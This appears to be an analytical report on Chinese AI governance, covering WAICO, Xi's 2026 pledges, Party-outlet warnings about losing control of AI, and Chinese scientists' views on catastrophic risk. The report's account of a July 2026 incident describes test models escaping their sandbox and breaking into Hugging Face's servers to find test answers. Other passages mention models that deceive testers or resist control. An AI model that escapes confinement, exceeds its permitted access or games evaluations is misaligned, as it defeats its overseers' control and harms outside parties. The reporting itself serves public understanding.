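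WAICO's powers look modest, and its listed functions are those of a standards and development agency. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from a Russian business site, adds aligning national AI strategies, joint research and teaching, and spreading AI in industry and medicine. One of WAICO's stated aims is to promote "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, but nothing in either list would let it inspect a laboratory or stop a member from releasing a model.

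Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) covers the organisation's legal status, seat and aims but doesn't mention a budget, members' contributions or voting rules. If China pays most of the costs, as the host of a new body often does, other members will find it harder to resist Chinese preferences on standards.

It is also unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Standing Committee of China's parliament, the National People's Congress, approved ratification on 6 November, and the Foreign Ministry said China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, which keeps the treaty's records, according to Татар-информ (2026). Клерк.ру gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's resolution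 and may have confused the two.

WAICO members have nevertheless met. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing where Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics and said they found some support.

### Xi's pledges of July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi made three pledges to developing countries. China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would set up AI application centres with the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN (South-East Asia), CELAC (Latin America and the Caribbean), the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

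The training pledge is small for its audience, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the world's 130 or so developing countries. The places may not all be new. Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the NDRC, had said in June that China already ran similar exchanges and training programmes regularly, but he did not say how many people had attended, so it is unclear how many of the 5,000 places are additional.

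MAZU is the most concrete of the three and probably the easiest to check, because a country either has a working warning system or does not. A good one saves lives in places with few weather stations. The centres are the vaguest, since Xi gave no locations, dates or budgets, and a centre could be anything from a building with computers in it to an annual meeting.

Four months later, officials were mostly reporting progress on the organisation. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China would keep working to make WAICO operational and focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Six days earlier, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC had promised a batch of "down-to-earth" results as soon as possible, 第一财经 reported. Neither account of these remarks mentions a training place filled, a centre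 opened or a country newly connected to MAZU. Four months is early in a five-year programme, so this is weak evidence about whether China will deliver.

### The exclusion argument

Chinese leaders present these offers as a way to keep developing countries from being left behind. In his speech, Xi called AI the "new engine" of world growth and compared it with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries that missed those earlier technologies, or got them late, stayed poorer for generations. If AI matters as much, a country without computing power, data or trained people will fall behind in the same way. Xi therefore called on governments to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". He did not say what the old injustice was, but an audience from Africa and Asia would probably have thought of colonial powers that industrialised first and used the advantage against them.

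The argument is also about who writes the rules. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary on China's ratification of WAICO, says that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance, and that this governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology. On this view, unequal rule-making will perpetuate unequal access to AI, because the countries that write the rules already have the technology.

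Chinese texts do not explicitly rank exclusion above every other danger, and in the same speech Xi asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI to stay under human control. But his offers reflected that ranking, since every figure he gave for China's future help concerned access to AI rather than research on AI safety or the testing of dangerous models.

Much of China's argument is right, and people with no stake in Chinese diplomacy make it too. Guterres told the conference that computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated and that developing countries get very little AI investment, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said no country should remain merely a consumer of AI. The point about representation is also fair, because AI systems built elsewhere will affect schools, jobs and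 public services in countries whose governments had no part in setting the standards. Training also has a safety benefit, since a ministry with nobody who understands AI cannot judge whether a system it has bought is reliable.

People can also use the exclusion argument to object to slowing AI down, although Xi did not mention a slowdown in Shanghai. On this view, if the leading countries agreed to stop at today's level, their companies would keep the strongest models and everyone else would be prevented from catching up. Rich countries would also be asking for caution just as others had begun to benefit.

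The argument that a slowdown would exclude poorer countries is strong against rules that would keep existing models, or the chips to run them, away from those countries. It is much weaker against a limit that applies only to training the most capable new systems. A hospital in Zambia could go on using existing models, and latecomers would have more time to catch up. Such a limit would restrict the United States and China, but it would have little direct effect on most of WAICO's members, because almost none of them builds frontier models. The exclusion argument therefore protects China's freedom to develop AI more than it protects Zambia's, and Zambians have reason to distinguish their interests from China's.

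The argument treats AI as a benefit that the world has shared unfairly and should share more widely. This fits poorly with dangers that cross borders. If a system built in California or Hangzhou helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, or escaped its operators' control and attacked computer networks, people in Lesotho would be exposed whether or not their government had data centres and a seat in Shanghai. They might well suffer more than Americans or Chinese, because poorer countries tend to have weaker health systems and cyber defences. Wider access would not protect them, and it could add to the danger if it put very capable systems within reach of more people who would misuse them.

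Developing countries therefore have an interest both in catching up and in how careful the leading developers are. Chinese officials appeal far more to the wish to catch up. They could serve both interests through WAICO, for example by having it carry out the Action Plan's proposals for countries to share threat information and recognise each other's assessments, but neither is among WAICO's reported functions.

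At the Beijing meeting, Iran warned of a military danger from abroad. Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, a foreign ministry official, said that the United States and Israel had used AI in their war on Iran and that 168 pupils at a school in Minab had died as a result. He also demanded fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models and attacked "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions. His speech combined access and harm in a way Xi's did not, but the harm he described was done by hostile governments. Members of a forum that takes up such complaints may find it harder to discuss accidents that could start in their own laboratories, including China's.

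### What China gains, and the doubts

The offer serves China's interests, because developing countries are a market for Chinese models and equipment and have most of the votes at the UN. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). He also read Xi's speech as a signal that China can be a reliable partner for developing countries and will not let the United States monopolise the technology. Xi's complaint in Shanghai about "overstretching" national security was an old one about American restrictions, and governments that worry about being cut off themselves share it.

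Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described WAICO in DigiChina's collection as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She pointed out that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology had not been very successful. But she thought this offer was more attractive than most, because developing countries cannot afford the best American models and are wary of taking rules from institutions they did not build. She would judge WAICO by whether a broader range of countries signed.

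Only some of them have signed. Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania joined the list within two weeks, but no G7 or EU government is known to have accepted an invitation. A defender could reply that an organisation meant for the Global South does not need Germany as a member. An October opinion piece in The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without having any authority. If members adopt common technical standards and most of them buy from China, they could end up following Chinese practice without anyone enforcing it.

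Schaefer also worries that WAICO is a way of moving the Global South onto China's "stack", the chips, models and software that work together. China's official reply is that its technology is open. Wang Ruomeng said in November that China would keep promoting open-source AI and wanted each country to build systems suited to its own culture and needs. Zhou had earlier said that China rejected "technological monopolies". The reply has some merit, because a government that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers doesn't need Beijing's permission to keep using it. But it may still depend on Chinese engineers, updates and equipment, and on standards drawn up with Chinese products in mind. Buying from American companies creates dependence too, often on a closed service that the supplier can withdraw. A poor country may do better to ask how hard it would be to leave either supplier,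 and whether using both would make leaving easier.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted China's promises to respect diversity. Xi had said that AI should not erode the uniqueness of other countries' cultures, and the CAC devoted a section of its new initiative on AI agents to "respecting diverse governance models". Costigan found no convincing evidence in the documents that Beijing would put these promises ahead of its own political preferences. For example, she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model from its government's data, its ethnic minorities' languages and the traditional characters that mainland China has replaced.

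Beijing would answer that Taiwan is part of China, so a promise about other countries does not apply. That answer is consistent, but it shows that China decides which cultures the promise covers. Most WAICO members have a more practical concern. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta that adopts a Chinese model would want to know how much of the CAC's political control is built into it. If the ministry has the model's parameters and some skilled engineers, it can check the model and retrain it.

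Costigan also thought Beijing's claim to be part of the developing world was becoming less convincing as its economic power grew. But she judged that its offers to protect countries from exclusion probably matter more than critics in Washington allow, at least in countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of them. Ethiopia's explanation for joining WAICO fits that judgement. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry talks about digital transformation, international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", without taking a side between Washington and Beijing.

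## What have Chinese leaders and Party outlets warned about AI?

In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi offered training and technology to developing countries and also warned that people could lose control of AI. Chinese officials had been giving similar warnings abroad for at least three years, and a Party journal went further that November. The table lists the main warnings by date.

| Date | Who | Audience | Key words | Danger meant |
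|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | UN Security Council | "runaway wild horse" | AI beyond human control; machines that kill on their own |
| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier | World Economic Forum, Davos | "gray rhino" | Reckless competition between countries |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi Jinping | Politburo | "unprecedented" risks | Not specified |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Foreign governments | "unprecedented" risks | General |
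| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | World AI Conference, Shanghai | "forestall loss of control" | AI escaping human control, without an example |
| 24 July 2026 | Zhong Yan, on the website of *Qiushi* | Party members and the public | a "real" risk | AI agents that break out of their limits |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Readers of the internet regulator's magazine | six risks, political security first | Threats to Party rule, then others |
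| 16 November 2026 | Qing Yuan, in *Qiushi* | Party officials | "threaten human survival" | AI with goals at odds with people's |
| 26 November 2026 | Fu Xiaoqiang, head of the think tank CICIR | Readers of the Central Party School's newspaper | prepare for the worst | Threats that officials fail to spot in time |

The warnings came from increasingly senior leaders, first an ambassador, then a vice-premier, then Xi. None of them described how AI might cause a catastrophe. Qing Yuan, a writer with no stated office, wrote the bluntest sentence.

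### Warnings abroad, 2023 to early 2025

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told a Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023 that countries should regulate the development of AI so that it did not become a "runaway wild horse", and ensure that "risks beyond human control" and killing by autonomous machines never occurred. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, quotes the speech. Zhang also said that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". That demand is more practical than most of what Chinese leaders have said since, because engineers can test whether a system will stop. The Chinese scientist Zeng Yi warned the Council of human extinction, but Zhang did not go that far.

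In November 2024, Xi and then US President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders have rarely agreed with a foreign government on a specific limit on AI. This limit covers only one military use and does not restrict how capable AI systems may become.

Ding Xuexiang, a member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee at the top of the Party, warned about AI at Davos the day after Donald Trump returned to office. His warning focused more on governments than on the technology. He told foreign business and political leaders that if countries continued their "reckless competition" in AI, they would meet a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He hoped AI would be "Ali Baba's treasure cave" instead of a "Pandora's Box", and he proposed that countries work out "robust rules" under the UN.

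Ding blamed the danger on competition between countries and wanted the UN to write the rules. Both positions suited China, since the first implies that American efforts to stay ahead are part of the danger, and China has many friends at the UN. Competition could still be dangerous, because companies and governments in a race have less time for testing, and many Western researchers share this worry. But the speech does not make clear whether Ding feared that AI would escape control, that a hostile state would use it, or that the race itself would end in conflict.

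### The "unprecedented" pairing

At the Politburo's study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought development opportunities China had never had before (前所未有) and risks and challenges it had never met before (前所未遇). He called for laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

This statement was important because Xi made it to the Party's top leaders, who had no need of a diplomatic message. But it was a small part of a session mostly about chips, software and talent. The pairing also closely matches the doctrine of coordinating development and security, so it does not commit anyone to putting one ahead of the other. In July the Action Plan used the same pairing in its opening paragraph. On the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, called in Shanghai for a global governance framework with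 "broad consensus as soon as possible".

Officials have repeated the call for monitoring, warning and response systems more consistently than the word "unprecedented". The call reappears in the State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025 and in Xi's speech of July 2026. Unlike that word, it gives ministries something to build, and officials who repeat it over 15 months are probably building such systems, or at least expect ministries to.

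The Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, used sharper language on 9 January 2026, when it printed a dialogue on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi. The dialogue is the Chinese original of "Better slow than sorry," which China Daily ran in English a month later. In Peng and Zeng (2026), Zeng, speaking as a scientist, pleads for a slower pace, but Peng's questions also contain warnings. Peng said that if a superintelligent system had a flaw or escaped control, the effects would cross borders. He added that some developed countries had "the accelerator to the floor" in their superintelligence research, but did not say whether China was racing too.

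### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi made four proposals in Shanghai, and the second, after one on innovation, was about risk. According to the official English text, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, he began that proposal by saying that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity". He asked governments to take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), the official terms for risks within the AI system itself and risks that follow from its use, but gave no examples of either. He then called for laws and for monitoring, warning and response systems to prevent misuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control".

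In his next sentence, which takes up about a quarter of the passage on risk, Xi said countries should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. Beijing uses the quoted phrase for American restrictions on technology, above all the export controls on advanced chips. Xi was in effect telling foreign governments to guard against dangerous AI without using the danger as a reason to restrict China's access to technology.

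The two demands are compatible, since someone can sincerely fear a technology and also suspect a rival of exploiting that fear. But quoting only the first makes Xi sound readier to accept limits than he was. The MIRI memo, for example, quotes the passage up to "always under human control" and omits the sentence about national security.

Xi mentioned loss of control in only one clause, at the end of a speech of more than a thousand words. Because AI was advancing "at a staggering speed", he said, people had to develop it for good, make oversight "precise and effective", and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not say how a system might escape, how likely that was, or what harm would follow. "Refine" also implies that the measures already exist and need only improvement, which is a more optimistic view than most researchers in the field would take.

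Xi's general language about risk had become milder. In 2025 he had called both the opportunities and the risks unprecedented. In Shanghai he used the word only for the pace of innovation, and he paired "great opportunities" with "challenges to governance". He may have softened his wording because he was hosting a conference meant to win partners for Chinese technology. Zhang had used the image of a "runaway wild horse", but Xi described AI as a "fine steed" that China wanted to see gallop "with both speed and stability".

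Rebecca Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by loss of control as foreign safety researchers do, which affects how much to read into Xi's clause. Those researchers are usually thinking about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They fear that a capable system will pursue some other goal and resist correction.

The text of the speech mostly supports her. Xi came closest to discussing alignment when he said "we must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values", but this was in his third proposal, on respect between civilisations. The worry there is that AI will wear away countries' cultures, which even a perfectly obedient system could do. But a head of state is unlikely to define a technical term in a ceremonial speech, so his silence is weak evidence that his advisers don't understand the problem.

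### How Party outlets handled the subject

Party writers had not settled on a line before the speech. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister magazine of the Party journal *Qiushi*, invited three scholars to discuss AI. The first, Yang Jianlei, argued that AI is a system of statistical modelling, not a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. In Marxist terms, he called it a new tool of production with no consciousness or moral responsibility of its own. He warned that public misunderstandings, such as panic about machines replacing humans or the belief that algorithms could solve everything, could very well lead to "strategic misjudgement" (战略误判).

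Yang was therefore warning against fear of AI. He said China had to seize the chance that AI offered, and he listed what held it back, starting with high-end training chips. He apparently thought the country would lose that chance if officials took the panic seriously. But classifying AI as a tool does not settle whether it is dangerous, because a system can do great damage without being conscious if it has a badly chosen goal and the means to pursue it.

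A *Qiushi* commentary of 15 July, published under the pen name Wen Ping, also used the image of a tool. Its title translates as "Let technology always be a human tool", and Xi spoke of a "trusted tool" two days later. On 19 July, *Qiushi*'s website published its commentator's explanation of the line about the fine steed. The commentator listed algorithmic bias, "information cocoons" (feeds that show people only what they already like) and the abuse of data as risks that were already appearing, but did not include loss of control, which Xi had just mentioned. The commentator wrote that "stability without speed is stagnation" and that speed without stability is recklessness.

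Events in the United States changed the tone within a week. In mid-July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Zhong Yan described the incident on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, under a headline about who should take the blame for AI that may escape control. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to see how well they could find and exploit security flaws, but it had not allowed them direct access to the internet. The models escaped through a flaw in the barrier around them. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material for the test, and broke into its servers to look for it. Zhong Yan compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

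Zhong Yan then explained the danger much as an alignment researcher would. The commentary retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which uses up the Earth to do it. The machine has no ill will and removes obstacles because they are in the way of its task. Zhong Yan concluded that checking every sentence an AI produces will not make it safe if it can act, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never thought of. This is significant for a Party outlet to write because the CAC spent years checking what chatbots say, and the commentary gives a clear reason why such checks are not enough.

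The commentary presents the likelihood of loss of control as debated. Zhong Yan cited Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics who puts the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10 to 20 percent, and then Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who thinks the fear is exaggerated. Zhong Yan concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a "real" risk rather than science fiction. All the experts named are foreign, although several well-known Chinese scientists have given similar warnings.

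The policy conclusions are more familiar. Zhong Yan wrote that people must never refuse to develop and use AI, and should speed up its governance as they develop it. The commentary argues that the European Union regulates so strictly that it hampers innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, and it presents the break-in as a result of the American approach. It proposes guardrails on leading companies' models, clear limits on what agents may decide, and records of what they do. It ends, as Xi's passage on risk did, by opposing the use of national security to restrict others. Admitting the risk was easy in this case because the failure was an American company's, so the way Party outlets handled a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory would reveal more about official attitudes.

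Chinese state media also reported extinction warnings in September as foreign news. On 10 September, *Global Times*, a newspaper in the People's Daily group, reported that three researchers at the American company Anthropic had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). *Global Times* credited the story to the American outlet Axios, and the website of Guangming Daily, another Party newspaper, republished it. Chinese editors were evidently free to print extinction warnings when Americans made them about American AI.

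### Chen Yixin's six risks

Three days later, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. The magazine's readers include many officials who enforce AI rules. Halter (2026) writes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that the essay drew wide attention in China and abroad. Chen used standard official vocabulary, including Xi's thought on making China a "cyber power" and phrases from the Shanghai speech. He set out six risks from AI and put political security first.

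Political security means above all the safety of the regime, so a minister who puts it first is saying that the worst thing AI could do is weaken the Party's hold on power. Halter likewise concludes that the leadership as a whole worries mainly about AI's effect on the Party's political control. Halter also notes that Chinese leaders and technology executives said fairly little about runaway AI development that September, while the heads of American companies were calling for a slower pace.

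The order of the list is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The national security white paper sets the same priority, and a security minister would be expected to follow it on almost any subject. His job is also to protect the regime, just as the CAC's is to police the internet. Officials in charge of laboratories or hospitals might rank the risks differently. The same month, the technical committee under the CAC published a new version of its safety framework, which covered AI that improves itself and deceives its users.

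Still, the choice of author and magazine matters because Chen was writing for people who can order a company to withdraw a chatbot. If they take their priorities from him, the state will watch most carefully for output that threatens the Party. Some of that work would also help against other dangers, since inspectors who check a model for forbidden content already have access to it. But they would need different skills to test whether it deceives its operators or resists being shut down.

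### The *Qiushi* article and the "intelligence explosion"

The most strongly worded warning appeared on 16 November 2026, in that year's twenty-second issue of *Qiushi*, in an article on the practical challenges of governing AI globally signed Qing Yuan (青原). In a paragraph on cross-border risks, Qing Yuan calls it still more alarming that frontier models "already show signs of breaking free of human constraints". The article says that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that do not match human expectations, and there might even be major security risks that "threaten human survival".

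Qing Yuan's sentence names the consequence of losing control of AI, which Xi had not done. It also presents the fear without attributing it to anyone, whereas Zhong Yan and *Global Times* had reported the fears of foreigners. Unlike the earlier warnings, it describes a failure of alignment, since the danger comes from the AI's own goals. Arcesati's doubt may still hold for Xi, but someone writing in the Party's main theoretical journal was using the idea in more or less the sense it has abroad.

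Readers disagree about how to translate 智能爆发. In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term for a process in which AI improves its own design, each improvement makes the next one easier, and its abilities soon far exceed people's. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that some Chinese readers prefer the looser "intelligence burst". Under that translation, Qing Yuan may mean only that AI is advancing very quickly.

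Chinese usage allows both readings. The word 爆发 can mean an eruption, an outbreak or a sudden boom, and Yang Jianlei used it in June for the boom in deep learning (深度学习的爆发), without suggesting that machines would redesign themselves. Chinese writers who want the technical term often choose 爆炸, the ordinary word for an explosion. But Qing Yuan's argument points towards the technical sense. Earlier in the article, Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced agents show signs of "continual self-evolution", so existing methods of assessment cannot easily predict what they will be able to do.

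I wouldn't put much weight on the choice of translation, since both end with AI acquiring the wrong goals and endangering human survival. They differ over how AI would reach that point. The stronger translation matters mainly to people who want to know whether Chinese officials expect AI to improve itself without human help, because self-improving AI would give governments far less time to react.

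### How much the article counts for

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The sources above support his assessment. Zhong Yan's commentary appeared on the journal's website, which ranks below the printed journal, and went no further than calling the risk real. Xi's speech ranks far above both but contains much less about existential risk.

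Other readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan's byline lists no office that would give the article authority, and the name may well be a pen name, like Wen Ping's. Outsiders cannot tell which ministry or Party commission, if any, was behind the article. The issue appeared three days before Xi met Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, but the timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic signal because *Qiushi* comes out twice a month on a fixed schedule.

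On balance, the article shows that editors at the top of the Party's press considered the danger fit to state as fact. They would not have printed it if they thought it contradicted the leadership. A leader repeating the phrase would be much better evidence that leaders agree with it. Xi has previously taken up a phrase about human control from science ministry experts.

The warning closes the article's list of existing dangers. Qing Yuan writes that criminals forged politicians' voices with AI in several countries in 2026 and used it to attack urban water and power systems. Qing Yuan adds that armies were deploying autonomous weapons, and that AI command systems left commanders less time to decide, so a machine's error could escalate a conflict. According to Qing Yuan, all these risks spread quickly across borders, and no country can handle them alone.

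The article therefore uses human extinction as its last and largest argument for international cooperation. It does not use it to argue for a pause and, as jacquesthibs also notes, contains no call to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is the main thing" and that fears should not bring limits on it, according to a Russian report.

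Qing Yuan devotes more space to the gap between rich and poor countries than to human survival. The article cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of AI venture capital. It also blames "individual countries" for treating AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. In Qing Yuan's view, this has eroded trust between the major powers and blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

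The last point is partly fair, because governments that restrict each other's technology will find it harder to share test results. But the argument makes Washington responsible for the lack of cooperation and leaves out steps China could take even if the United States kept all its controls, such as publishing its tests of dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents in its laboratories.

### Preparing for the worst

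Ten days after the *Qiushi* article, Fu Xiaoqiang wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the school that trains senior Party officials. Fu is president of CICIR, the think tank close to the Ministry of State Security. *Segurança Nacional* (2026), in the Portuguese-language newspaper *Hoje Macau*, reports his warning that "technology runs ahead and institutions lag behind", so that risks pile up where there are no rules yet. He asked Party and state leaders to take prevention more seriously and prepare for the worst possible cases.

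Most of the worst cases Hoje Macau reports are threats to the state. Deepfakes and manipulation could destroy public trust, alter people's emotional state and interfere with government decisions. A cyberattack, a false story or a break in a supply chain could set off a chain reaction through the economy and the financial system. Fu also accused unnamed countries of using their technological lead to contain rivals. The newspaper's account doesn't mention AI escaping control. His subject was national security as a whole, and AI was one of several technologies he covered, including quantum computing and gene editing.

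Fu's main remedy was a national network that would use AI and large amounts of data from many state bodies to detect technological, financial, biological and computer threats in real time. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 had already encouraged the use of AI "to prevent AI risks", and Qing Yuan proposes AI tools to help regulators keep up. This makes sense for forged videos and cyberattacks, which are too numerous for people to check by hand. It is a less obvious answer to the danger of runaway AI that Qing Yuan describes, since a state that relies on AI to watch for that danger needs to be sure it still controls the monitoring system. Fu also wanted faster legislation on AI, less dependence on foreign technology, and stronger central leadership by the Party over national security.

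## How do Chinese scientists and AI companies speak of catastrophic risk?

By the time *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI might threaten human survival, several of China's best-known scientists had been saying so under their own names for more than three years. They also say more than the journal did about why the problem is hard. People at China's AI companies talk about the risk less. Some of their engineers see disaster as a distant worry, and Zhipu, a leading company, has made self-improving AI a research goal.

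### Yao, Zeng and Xue

Andrew Yao, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him as saying, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people.

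MIRI's memo quotes Yao warning in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and calling for attention to "existential risks". Testers learn about a system by watching what it does, so a model that behaved well only while someone was checking would pass. Yicai's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (2025) reports a more theoretical concern that Yao raised a month later, that AI has none of the theoretical guarantees traditional algorithms can have.

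Zeng Yi has gone further in warning of extinction. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that people had not given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding some might take decades. In a 2024 interview he said that such a system might see people the way people see ants. At a public discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to do it.

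Zeng's last claim is the easiest of the three to defend because it doesn't depend on guessing what a superintelligence would want. A developer could refute it by describing a method of control that works. A critic could reply that engineers usually learn to make things safe while building them, so nobody should expect a proven method for controlling a machine that doesn't exist yet. That is reasonable for most machines, but it assumes that people would survive the early mistakes.

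At the same event, Xue Lan, who studies technology policy at Tsinghua, said there were many regional and bilateral agreements on AI, but the efforts were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Chinese state newspapers make much the same complaint. But Xue also co-wrote, with Yao, a 2024 article in the journal *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

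The three men's names recur on most of the international statements that Chinese scientists have joined.

| Date | Statement | Chinese names include | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Zeng | Laboratories should pause their largest training runs |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* | Zeng | Extinction risk deserves the priority given to pandemics and nuclear war |
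| October 2023 | Open letter from a meeting in Oxford | Yao | Uncontrolled development could pose unacceptable risks to humanity |
| May 2024 | Article in *Science* | Yao, Xue | Governments and companies should manage extreme risks |

In the autumn of 2023, Yao and several other Chinese academics also called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits for advanced systems, instant shutdown procedures, and 30 percent of developers' research budgets to go to safety. These demands would bind Chinese companies as much as American ones, and they go further than anything a Chinese leader has proposed. But signing a letter is easy and the same few names recur, so the signatures are weak evidence of what most Chinese AI researchers think.

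### CnAISDA, China's answer to the safety institutes

In late 2023 Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Yao, Xue and Zeng helped build it, as did Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now runs a security centre at Tsinghua, although CnAISDA's website does not list her.

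CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. According to Singer and colleagues, its main job is to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes, and it also advises the government. Because it is a network, the government did not have to choose among groups in Beijing and Shanghai that each hoped to become the national institute.

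CnAISDA has little power. In June 2025 it did not test models itself, could not require companies to submit them, and seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English, an odd choice for a body meant to influence Chinese companies. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

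The document that the organisation's members presented in Paris is bolder than the organisation itself. It calls for international scientific agreement on "red lines", and for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. The English text calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". A threshold is a level of ability agreed in advance at which somebody has to act. The Chinese text calls for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds, but it keeps both "catastrophic" and "existential". A body with official backing therefore wrote of existential risk in Chinese 21 months before the *Qiushi* article.

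How much backing CnAISDA has is uncertain. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support" but did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues think the support may have come from the NDRC, the planning commission. They also judge that Beijing supported CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in international discussions, and less out of fear of catastrophe.

Its leading members have closer ties to the government than the organisation does. Xue advises the State Council from outside, and Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. Such ties matter because, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues, scholars help to inspire and frame Chinese policy, which does not all come from Xi. The clearest example is Xue, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms on human control that Xi later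 echoed.

Singer and colleagues suggest that CnAISDA may also have influenced Xi's warning to the Politburo in April 2025. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the warning came soon after the group's launch. The 2024 plenum had already called for a system to supervise AI safety, so officials had another reason to raise the subject.

### Why engineers see the danger as far off

Engineers at Chinese AI companies tend to be calmer about catastrophic risk. In September 2026, when American researchers' warnings were widely reported, some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories saw the apocalypse as something like a rich country's problem, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Indian newspaper Mint (2026). They believed their laboratories were months or more behind American ones, and that the technology was still too young to threaten humanity's existence.

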